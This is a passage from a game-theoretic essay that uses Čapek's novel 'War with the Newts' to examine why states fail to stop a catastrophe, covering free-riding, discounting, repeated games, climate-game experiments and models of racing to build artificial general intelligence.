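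The gain from arming stays at 2 in the ten-state game but grows in the novel, because stopping becomes more expensive than never having started. When the International Bureau of Employment considers a ban on newt labour, delegates of both employers and workers say that one factory in five would close. X's critics add that farmers, who now grow maize and potatoes for the newts, would be ruined.

Suppose this dependence raises the value of continuing from 2 to 12. This exceeds the expected harm of 10 to each state when all ten arm, so the upper limit in the condition no longer holds. Each government would now refuse an embargo even if it were certain that everybody would obey it. Verification and penalties can help states that all want the same agreement, but these states would no longer want one. In that case, a treaty could have worked early in the trade, but that period would have ended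 long before anyone saw a flood.

The harm also grows. If each armed state now added 3 percentage points to the chance of a flood, the harm to all would be 30, and a gain of 12 would again fall between one state's share of the harm, 3, and the total. By the time a fifth of Europe is under water, I would guess that the harm exceeds the profits and the dilemma is back. But by then the newts have so many suppliers that they can replace any one of them, so a single state that stops selling hardly lowers the risk. Its own share of the harm is close to zero, which leaves it almost no reason to stop.

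A more serious difficulty is that the flood in the game is a chance event whose probability depends on how many states have armed. In the novel, Chief Salamander decides whether to cause the flood, and he watches what each state does. He sinks four grain ships bound for Liverpool when Britain holds back explosives, and he offers gold to governments that will sell him land. That makes him an eleventh player who can punish abstention and pay for defection, so he can widen the gap of 1 between arming and staying out as much as he likes.

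His lawyers at Vaduz use this well. They offer to negotiate with the whole conference or with any state separately, and they point out that the price of land will fall as the continents shrink, so those who sell early will do best. Jervis describes a similar pressure on the white population of Rhodesia in the 1970s. Most would stay if most others stayed, but if many were going to leave, everyone wanted to get out before property prices collapsed. Guaranteeing a fair price to those who left late would have made people more willing to stay. The equivalent at Vaduz would have been a promise to share the losses of whichever country the newts flooded next. The conference instead offered such countries loans and weapons.

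Unlike a chance event, an enemy who makes decisions can negotiate. X had thought the newts' silence worse than any demand, because demands would have allowed concessions and bought time. But concessions make sense only with an opponent who can be satisfied. Jervis wants statesmen to understand each other's fears, but he also says that British leaders between the wars mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances, and that a policy suited to such a man helped to destroy Europe. The newts' population keeps growing, and when the delegates ask for a promise to leave Europe alone for ever in exchange for central China, the newts' lawyer proposes twenty years.

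### Who counts the gain?

The game so far treats each state as a single player with one set of accounts. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, gives a reason to doubt that states behave this way. Some benefits, such as protection from a flood, go to every member of a group whether or not they helped to obtain them. In a large group one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so self-interested members leave the work to others, and it doesn't get done unless someone compels them or offers a private reward for taking part. In a small group each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile. A few people who each have a lot at stake can therefore defeat millions who have more at stake in total.

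Suppose arming the newts is worth 0.5 to a state and does an expected harm of 1 to its own people. In the ten-state game that state would not arm. But if each unit is a billion pounds and five companies share the gain, each company gets £100 million, while the loss spread over 40 million people is £25 each. The companies will lobby the ministry, and hardly anyone will spend a day and a train fare to oppose them. The state may then arm against its own interest. It does not need a treaty with other states to make stopping worthwhile, because it would gain by stopping alone.

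The novel partly supports Olson's contrast between a few winners and many losers. The Syndicate is rich and organised, while the societies against the newts that spring up in almost every country after X's pamphlet mostly paint threats on fences. But the contrast is too sharp for Čapek's world, where the newts bring full employment and unions defend the trade because their members' wages depend on it. When Australian workers threaten a general strike over imported newts, the Syndicate offers their unions six shillings for each one, and the unions ask for ten. Olson thought large unions relied on compulsory membership and private benefits, so the unions' ability to organise fits his account, but he might be surprised at how widely the gains were spread. Povondra's son tells his dying father that the fault is everyone's, because they all wanted as much out of the newts as they could get.

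Olson's argument also applies between states, where he expected small members of a group to take advantage of large ones. If one of the ten states had so much coast and shipping that it would lose 250 in a flood, its expected loss from its own arming would be 2.5, more than the gain of 2. It would not arm whatever the others did, and they would benefit from the lower risk while continuing to arm. Britain is the closest example. It has the most shipping to lose, bans newts from its own shores and is the only power at Vaduz to ask for an embargo, while its neighbours sell it caviar at £25 a box. But the secret fortress in the Channel means that Britain had been arming newts too.

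## Would more patient decision-makers have stopped in time?

In the arming game, all ten states armed even though none was impatient. But real governments discount the future, and they can easily give little weight to a flood that is a generation away. Adding a delay to the game separates the damage caused by impatience from the damage the states would do to one another even if they were patient.

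### A flood twenty years away

Suppose arming still brings a state 2 at once, but the flood it makes more likely comes only after 20 years. This is roughly the pace of the novel, in which Povondra's son is a boy early in the trade and a grown man when the water reaches Europe. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the expected harm of 1 that each state's arming does to every state counts as 0.55 today. If all ten arm, the total for each state is 5.5. A state deciding for itself compares 2 with 0.55 and arms, whereas a single government of all ten would compare 2 with 5.5 and not arm.

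| Discount rate | Harm to each state if one arms | Harm to each state if all ten arm | A state on its own | A united world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.00 | 10.0 | arms | holds back |
| 3 percent | 0.55 | 5.5 | arms | holds back |
| 7 percent | 0.26 | 2.6 | arms | holds back |
| 20 percent | 0.03 | 0.26 | arms | arms |

At a discount rate of 20 percent, even a united world arms its newts, because the discounted joint harm of 0.26 is less than the gain of 2. It chooses not to arm them only if the rate is below about 8.4 percent, where 10 / (1 + *r*)^20 equals 2.

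The divided states arm at every rate in the table. To hold back alone, a state would have to count a loss twenty years off as more than twice the same loss today, which means a discount rate of about minus 3.4 percent. So in this version of the game patience changes the outcome only for decision-makers who already act together. (Tan's model of a race goes further, and patience makes no difference in it.)

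US regulators use discount rates below 8.4 percent, but individuals appear far less patient. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Environmental Protection Agency discounts at 2 and 3 percent, and that the office overseeing federal regulation tells agencies to test both 3 and 7 percent. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33 percent a year on average, against about 5 percent in the models economists use for whole economies. The experimental estimates vary enormously and depend on the setting, so 33 percent is a rough figure. Still, a united government that discounted at its regulators' rates would stop, while one that discounted like the average experimental subject would be far too impatient to stop.

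The threshold discount rate also depends on how far away the flood is. A united world would hold back only at rates below about 3.3 percent if the flood were 50 years away, and below 1.6 percent if it were a century away. A government using 7 percent would arm if the flood were more than 24 years away. For slow disasters, then, even the lowest official American rate may be too high.

### Meeting the same rivals every year

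Governments deal with each other repeatedly, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each player can respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. For now, the model leaves out the delay, so the ten states choose afresh every year and each year's flood risk falls in that same year. A flood costs every state £100 billion but does not end the game. Each state stays unarmed as long as all the others do, and arms permanently once any state cheats.

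A cheat comes out 1 ahead in the year of cheating. From then on everyone arms, and the cheat gets −8 a year instead of 0. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one, so that *δ* = 1 / (1 + *r*). The later losses add up to 8*δ* / (1 − *δ*) in today's terms. Cheating doesn't pay if that sum is at least 1, which works out as

*δ* ≥ 1/9.

A discount factor of one ninth corresponds to a discount rate of 800 percent a year. The average experimental subject, at 33 percent, has a discount factor of 0.75, well above one ninth, and would keep the agreement. The threat is also believable, because once the others arm, each state's best reply is to arm too. If the ten states can see what is on one another's coasts, short-sightedness is hardly an obstacle to keeping the agreement.

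States can't see each other arming under the sea, so a state that does so gains 1 every year without consequence, and the threat fails however patient the state is. Patience even makes hidden cheating more attractive, since a patient state puts more value on future years of undetected gain.

Secrecy has to be nearly perfect to defeat the threat, however. Suppose a cheat runs a chance *q* of exposure each year. The threat still deters if *q* is at least *r*/8, where *r* is the discount rate, so at a rate of 3 percent a yearly chance of about 0.4 percent is enough. Čapek's governments run a much larger chance, since the French minister for the navy knows how his neighbours' arsenals are spaced. But by then France and its neighbours are all arming, which is the worst they had threatened to do to one another, so exposure brings no further punishment.

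Everyone arming year after year is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and patience doesn't determine which of the two the players reach. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024), in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?*, summarise the folk theorem, the general result that with enough repetition almost any level of cooperation can be an equilibrium, so the problem of cooperation becomes one of coordination. They also note its best-known weakness. If selfish players know which round is the last, they defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

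Bringing back the delay greatly weakens the threat of general arming, because the punishment is the flood itself, and a state that cares little about a flood 20 years away will care little about the punishment too. If the states choose every year, see cheating at once, and suffer each year's flood risk 20 years later, a cheat gains 2 minus the delayed harm of its own arming. The general arming that follows hurts it each year only by the amount that ten delayed harms exceed 2. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that is still 3.5 a year, which is plenty to deter cheating. But restraint breaks down at a discount rate of about 8 percent, whereas without the delay it survived up to 800 percent.

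Rival states that can monitor each other need almost exactly as much patience to stop in time as a united world does. If the governments in the novel discounted the future at 10 percent or more, greater patience would have been necessary, but it would have been sufficient only if they could also monitor each other and had started out unarmed.

### What players do when the reward comes late

In laboratory games, researchers can change the delay and keep everything else the same. For *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. Over ten rounds the players, who were anonymous and couldn't punish or reward each other, decided how much to pay into a climate account. If a group reached €120, half its total money, it averted "dangerous climate change" and each member earned a further €45.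 If it fell short, each member had a 90 percent chance of losing that €45. Players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. The account paid for an advertisement about climate change in a German newspaper.

The groups differed only in what happened to the €45. Some players received it the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the researchers spent it on planting oaks, which would store carbon for people decades later. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results:

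| When the reward comes | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

One of the oak groups got as far as €116, Jacquet (2013) adds in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

When the reward was cash, this was an assurance game. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group went home with €65, and a player in a group where nobody paid could expect €44.50. If the other five had put in €100 between them, the last €20 added a 90 percent chance of €45, worth about €40. A seven-week wait barely changes that, since €45 in seven weeks is worth €43 today even when discounted at 33 percent a year. Ordinary impatience is therefore too weak to explain the drop from seven successful groups to four. The drop may be chance, since a gap that large between two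 sets of ten groups would turn up more than a third of the time if the delay made no difference. Or players may have expected the others to lose interest, which could make a group fail even if nobody in it was very impatient.

The oak trees changed who benefited as well as when. A player who paid €20 for the trees never got any of it back, so a patient but selfish player would have paid nothing. In the abstract's words, the benefits were "spread over a much larger number of potential beneficiaries". The willingness to hit a costly target for strangers fell to zero, though people still gave up nearly a quarter of their money. If a group doesn't much want the trees, missing the target isn't a failure to coordinate.

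The paper's own remedy, which Walsh (2013) quotes in *Why We Don’t Care About Saving Our Grandchildren From Climate Change*, is "powerful short-term incentives to cooperate, such as punishment, reward or reputation". Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020), tried instead to change what players wanted. They reran the game with 180 people at the University of Western Australia, and groups again succeeded when the cash came the next day and failed when it was spent on planting trees. A third set of groups also played for trees, but before rounds 1, 4 and 7 they read short passages on the certainty of death, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of those who fought in the Second World War, and cooperation recovered. Since the experimenters wrote the passages, some players may have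 done what they thought was expected of them. But the payoffs were the same as in the groups that failed over trees, so at least part of that failure came from how little weight players gave to the future.

Hurlstone and his co-authors call climate change both a tragedy of the commons and a tragedy of the horizon. Jacquet's groups always had six members, so their game can't show how much each tragedy contributes. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, kept the horizon fixed and varied the number of people deciding. Visitors to a science festival in Montpellier managed a stock of 60 units through five "generations" of players. If a generation took 30 units or fewer, the stock recovered fully for the next; otherwise, everyone afterwards got nothing. In some games each generation was one person, who could take up to 60 units.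 In others it was three people, who could each take up to 20 without consulting one another. The trios earned three times as much per unit, so the most anyone could take was worth €9 in both versions.

Selfish players would have emptied the stock in both versions. Of the people deciding alone in the first generation, 97.8 percent held themselves to half or less. Among those deciding in threes it was 69.9 percent, and one greedy player can undo the restraint of two others. Bayle and colleagues estimate that the resource would last 4.7 generations on average under single decision-makers and 1.7 under trios. (That estimate treats each choice as simply restrained or not. Simulations with the actual amounts gave the trios a longer run, because some players took much less than their share and made up for others.)

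This looks like strong evidence that structure matters more than short-sightedness, but it has limits. The paper acknowledges that the visitors were probably more environmentally minded than most people, and the sums were small, averaging €2.58. Nobody asked the players what they expected the other two to do, so the explanation that pessimism about others drove them to take more is a guess, though a likely one. The "future generations" were other visitors to the same festival, whom the players' choices affected without any wait. The experiment shows that people will leave something for those who come after them, though less reliably in groups, but it provides little evidence about how they would treat a loss 20 years away.

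Egberts and colleagues tested a situation closer to the slow flood. In groups of four, over 20 rounds, each player could take up to 15 points a round, which benefited that player but harmed everyone in the group. The total harm was the same in both versions, but in one most of it arrived promptly and in the other it built up over many rounds. Taking was not significantly higher overall when harm came slowly, but it grew faster over time. The difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for when each player had first lost money in a round. People cut back after that first loss, which came later when harm was slow.

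The experiment also included people who played alone, with three computer players that copied what they had done in the previous round. These people had no rivals to fear, and taking points left them worse off, yet some still did it. People in real groups took clearly more. Both causes were therefore at work in the same experiment, since some people failed to see the harm coming and the dilemma of playing with others led to further taking. The earlier studies that Egberts and his co-authors review had mixed results. One found no overall effect of delay, and another found that people held back more in the first round when their damage was permanent.

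Neither the warnings nor the newts' first explosions stop Čapek's suppliers, who are still delivering with a fifth of Europe under water. They are less far-fetched than they seem. The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* describes a newer climate game by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, in which repeated damage during the game didn't reliably lead groups to pay more.

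### Is prevention worth it for people now alive?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophe even if they count only their present citizens. Much writing on catastrophe assumes instead that the reason to prevent it lies in the distant future, so only unusually patient people will care. The argument is a reply to longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, and some of whom hold that the loss of all future generations would outweigh almost anything. Shulman and Thornley say that a government acting on this view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

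Their own argument uses the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. Such an event would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so an American's risk of dying in one in the next ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

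They then estimate that a package of measures, including better protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, arms control and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They suppose that it would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They count all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, and discount at 7 percent, which reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive.

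The package would pass at any discount rate below about 12 percent, so if the figures are right, an administration needn't be especially patient to want it. But the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement, which they defend by saying that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand versions of the world consistent with what we know. If the true effect were half as large, the benefit at a 7 percent rate would be $323 billion and the package would fail. At a 3 percent rate and the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, however, even the halved effect would be worth about $800 billion, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1.

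A more expensive measure would create the same structure as the ten-state game. If the same 0.1 points cost $1 trillion, the measure would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth it for a coalition of nations that shared the bill. More patience would help here too, since a 2 percent discount rate would raise the benefit to the United States alone to about $1.04 trillion. But a country that already meant to free-ride would still do so.

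Other longtermists have objected to the argument. Some deny that the appeal to the future demands too much, because many moral traditions, including ones that look to what past generations handed down, would find it especially bad for one generation to end humanity, without requiring unlimited sacrifice from it. Others doubt that cost-benefit figures persuade anyone except the civil servants who have to use them, since voters and politicians may find such sums dull or even repellent. This second objection concerns how to win support rather than the arithmetic, but it matters if the case is to have any effect.

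If a government that discounts the future at 7 percent a year would gain by acting alone, neither a high official discount rate nor rivalry between states explains why it doesn't act. Shulman and Thornley blame domestic causes, namely that people find such disasters hard to imagine and politicians have little to gain from preventing them. They also blame free-riding of the kind Olson described.

### Does the fear of extinction make people less patient?

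Growiec and Prettner think it could backfire if a government tried to frighten people into taking a longer view. One reason to value the present over the future is that the future may come after we have died. Suppose each person has a chance *m* of dying in any given period, and humanity has a chance *M* of dying out. Someone who cares only about their own life multiplies the value of the future by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) for each period they look ahead, and it makes no difference to them which risk would kill them.

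People with children have a hedge against the first risk. If births replace deaths and parents care about their descendants' lives as much as their own, *m* drops out, leaving only 1 − *M*. Extinction kills the descendants too, so nobody can hedge against it. The result holds for a family and, in the long run, for a planner who cares about everyone. (A "selfish gene", which passes on only half of itself to each child, still discounts somewhat for ordinary death.) On this account, convincing people that *M* is higher than they thought makes them more impatient and less willing to pay now for safety later.

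In the model, extinction risk raises the effective discount rate, but only slightly at the levels of risk people usually discuss. A 17 percent risk per century is about 0.19 percent a year, which would raise a discount rate of 3 percent to roughly 3.2 percent. Extinction risk alone would have to be about 3 percent a year, or some 96 percent a century, to push a united ten-state world from a discount rate of 5 percent past the 8.4 percent threshold.

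The mechanism matters more for people who discount the future very little. For example, someone might value all future years equally and discount only for extinction. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, humanity can expect another 500 years, and cutting the risk to 0.1 percent adds 500 more. At a risk of 1 percent, it can expect 100 years, and a cut of the same size, to 0.9 percent, adds only 11. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, which summarizes a philosophical critique of the case for reducing existential risk, makes a similar point about future centuries, but adds that the value of reducing the risk could still be overwhelming if the world improves quickly and we can remove most of the risk.

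Growiec and Prettner allow only one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, approving it also makes them more patient. This exception is broad, since anyone deciding whether to pay for prevention is presumably considering measures they expect to work. The paradox then applies mainly to warnings that come without a remedy and to long-term spending on other things.

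Despite the paradox, a patient society may still be willing to give up a lot to avoid catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a companion paper by the same two economists, models a planner who weighs faster growth from AI against the chance that it ends humanity. Even when that chance looks almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, and the share grows as the planner discounts the future less.

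## Does the prospect of a bigger disaster make rivals hold back?

In the ten-state arming game, a state that would lose £250 billion in a flood instead of £100 billion does not arm, whatever the others do, so if all ten stood to lose that much, none would arm. People often explain the absence of nuclear war in a similar way, arguing that the worse the war would be, the less anyone wants to start it.

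The flood deters these states because each can lower the risk by staying out. In a race, holding back may not lower the risk at all, because the other side may go ahead anyway.

### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy a technology that could ruin them both. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work at least as well as people. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability *p* the technology is safe, and whoever deployed first wins a prize worth *V* while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each rival loses *D* no matter who caused it. The expected payoffs are

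going first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

going second: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Going first is better if *pV* is greater than *I*. The expected loss, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same on both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them.

Suppose the technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and the prize is worth 30. If nobody deploys, both rivals get 0.

| Loss to each in a disaster | Go first | Go second | Advantage of going first | Smallest prize that makes going first better than nobody deploying |
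|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 | 262.5 |

Going first is 14 better than going second in both rows. A rival will want to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad the disaster would be. But at a loss of 100, rivals should expect to lose by deploying unless the prize is worth at least 37.5. For any prize between 12.5 and 37.5, they race to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls this zone the "suicide region". A bigger disaster makes it larger, and at a loss of 1,000 it runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

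In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike can expect peace, so it compares the expected payoff of a first strike with the 0 it gets from peace. The prize needed to justify a strike therefore rises with the loss, from 37.5 to 262.5 in the example. The situation of the easily replaced suppliers late in Čapek's novel is closer to the race, because a supplier that stops selling still suffers the flood.

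The result holds however impatient the rivals are, because each discounts a future disaster equally whether it goes first or second. It also holds if one rival would lose more than the other, because each compares only its own two payoffs. Even if the second rival gets a quarter of the prize, the size of the disaster makes no difference, though the smallest prize worth racing for rises from 12.5 to 25. Tan proposes sharing the prize because winner-takes-all prizes make the pressure to race strong.

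The assumption that matters most is that the race is already under way and waiting gains no time. Suppose instead that the rival can't deploy for another year, and that a year of testing would remove a third of the risk. Waiting then raises the expected payoff from −6 to about 2.7, a gain of about 9. If the loss is 1,000, the gain from waiting is about 69, so a bigger disaster does encourage caution. Tan accepts that a leader who can reliably see that the rival is far behind would wait. The danger comes later, when a rival who is behind learns that the leader is nearly ready and rushes out an unsafe version first.

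The model also assumes that both rivals think the technology equally safe in either's hands. Suppose instead that each thinks its own version has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other's only 70 percent. Each would then expect going first to lower the risk of disaster, which raises the advantage of going first by a tenth of *D*. If *D* is 100, that increase covers the whole cost of deploying, so each would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The effect would reverse for a rival who admitted to being less careful, but few competitors are likely to admit that.

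Tan concludes that a small disaster would not slow such a race, because the rivals would learn that *D* is large but the advantage of going first would stay the same.

### Before the race begins

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's Rand Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models an earlier stage, when two countries are still choosing how fast to develop AGI. Each picks either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI first, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

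Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of winning. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal pace** | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whatever *c* is, because *c* cancels out, as in Tan. If the rival keeps a normal pace, accelerating is better only when *c* is below 20. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 20 and an assurance game when *c* is above 20. The assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both keep a normal pace and one in which both accelerate.

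Tan's reply is that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race, while the rival in Tan's model is already racing. The two models therefore disagree mainly about what each side expects of the other, and the table allows us to put a number on that. Accelerating brings an advantage of 20 in both columns, but it causes the extra danger only if the rival would have held back. If a country thinks there is a chance *q* that the rival will hold back, it does better to hold back too when

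*q* × *c* > 20.

If the disaster would cause a loss of 25, a country will hold back only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 20 percent for a loss of 100 and 2 percent for a loss of 1,000. A bigger disaster therefore makes restraint easier, unless the country is certain that its rival is racing. In that case *q* is zero, and no disaster is large enough to make the country hold back.

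This assumes that both countries see the same danger. If one puts the loss at 10, it will accelerate whatever the other does, like the seller who broke the embargo in the version of Vaduz with unequal players. If the other puts the loss at 1,000, it will be more alarmed, but the outcome will be the same. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. They also note that a second country's acceleration might add to the danger, whereas the model counts the same loss whether one country accelerates or both do. If it does, each country's own restraint lowers the risk, as in the arming game, and a big enough loss deters again.

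In a longer version, the countries choose a pace in every round and benefit from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Each country's threat to accelerate permanently if the other does can keep both at a normal pace, provided that they gain more from steady progress than from mutual acceleration and that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. When AGI seems closer, the final prize matters more and the threat becomes less effective.

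Other writers on the same race also see room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. They argue that the assumptions that make a country want to race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make racing extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

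### When nobody knows where the edge is

In a related case, climate researchers have studied whether countries will cut emissions enough to avoid a disaster that strikes past some threshold. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that this depends less on how bad the disaster is than on whether countries know where the threshold lies. If they know exactly how far they must cut emissions, and the loss greatly exceeds the cost of the cuts, no country wants to cause the disaster by falling short. The game is then an assurance game, and a treaty can settle who does what. If they know only a range, each cut makes the disaster just a little less likely for everyone, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

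Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an early experiment with a known threshold in 2008. Like the game that Jacquet and colleagues later ran with oak trees, it had six players with €40 each and a €120 target, but the players stood to lose their own remaining money. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, everyone in a group that fell short lost whatever they had left with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

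A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 at 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. So paying loses money on average at 10 percent, makes no difference at 50 and is clearly worthwhile at 90. Contributions rose at high risk, but most groups missed the target, and even at 90 percent only half of the ten groups reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that the groups that failed mostly fell just short. That is the worst result, since they paid most of the money and still faced the risk.

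Barrett thinks those groups failed because the players couldn't talk to each other, and that a treaty would have saved them. Suppose all six agree to pay €20 each and one pulls out. The other five would do best to cut their total to €84, because the sixth would then find it just worthwhile to pay the missing €36. The five would keep €23.20 each and the quitter only €4, so nobody would want to quit. This relies on the five sticking to the reduced offer and the quitter paying the rest, and real countries might do neither.

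*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory about thresholds with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, everyone in it lost money. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, and in others it was a random number between 100 and 200, drawn by spinning a wheel at the end. The loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

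| What players knew | Average proposal | Average bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Among players who knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one person broke a pledge. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed more but bought about half as much. Only four of their twenty groups bought enough to have any chance of escaping, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

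This follows from the prices. When the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. The buyer gains €0.20, of which €0.15 is the average saving from the lower risk and €0.05 is a direct return, while the whole group gains €2. As with arming the newts, a player who doesn't buy gains more than they lose from the added harm, but less than the group loses. With a known threshold of 150, by contrast, a player whose 15 chips complete the total pays €6 to avoid a loss of €15.

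Only a much bigger loss would help in this game. It would have to reach about €95, more than six times the actual amount, before an expensive chip was worth buying for an individual player. Even then, a player who expected nobody else to buy would have no reason to start, since 20 chips can't reach 100. Barrett discusses an extreme case, from the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the expected loss is infinite and every country should therefore do all it can without waiting for the others. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion because, in the climate case, each country's own effort lowers the risk.

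The same arithmetic can be used to work out how precisely people must know the threshold. At a loss of €15, the last chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer if the range is 10 chips wide but only €0.80 if it is 20 wide, so cooperation should pay only if the range is narrower than about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply near that width. No group succeeded when the range was 140 to 160 or wider, but 40 percent did when it was 145 to 155. With a larger loss, cooperation would pay over a wider range, so a bigger disaster can partly make up for less precise knowledge of the threshold, and vice versa.

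In real life people may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, recreated this with 240 people in groups of six, each person starting with 40 Australian dollars. Some groups knew that they had to collect $120 over ten rounds. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent collected at least $120, the midpoint of every range, but only 30 percent of the groups that never learned more did so. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 made little difference, with 40 percent of the warned groups reaching $120.

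Narrowing the range to $108–132 raised the figure to 70 percent, but with ten groups of each kind, the gap between 70 and 30 percent could be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range collected the $132 that would have made them safe, though it would have cost each player $2 more than a fair share of $120.

People were still more generous than self-interest predicts. The groups that never learned more collected $101, while self-interested players would have collected about $11. Earlier experiments also found that people give more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. So the fear of disaster made people give more, but usually not enough. In Čapek's novel, no government knows how many armed newts are too many, and the clearest warning any of them gets is an earthquake that has already destroyed part of Louisiana.

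### A race in the laboratory

Unlike these climate games, the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offered a prize for being first. Pairs of people recruited online played two companies in a technological race. In each round a player chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth one and a half. The unsafe move also paid more in that round whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

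A player who had made unsafe moves and then won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, while the rival lost nothing. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but from the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 56.4 percent of the time at 90 and 55.8 percent at 60. They also expected players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe play, and it didn't. After seeing how people behaved, they added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Players in that version chose the unsafe move 64.0 percent of the time, which was significantly more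 in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for players' backgrounds and the course of the race.

Part of the reason may be that a little unsafe play had such a high expected return. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules. Two players who always choose the safe move tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 99 at 90 percent. The higher risk barely reduces the temptation to make one unsafe move, but it cuts the expected earnings of two players who always choose the unsafe move from about 27 units each to 7.

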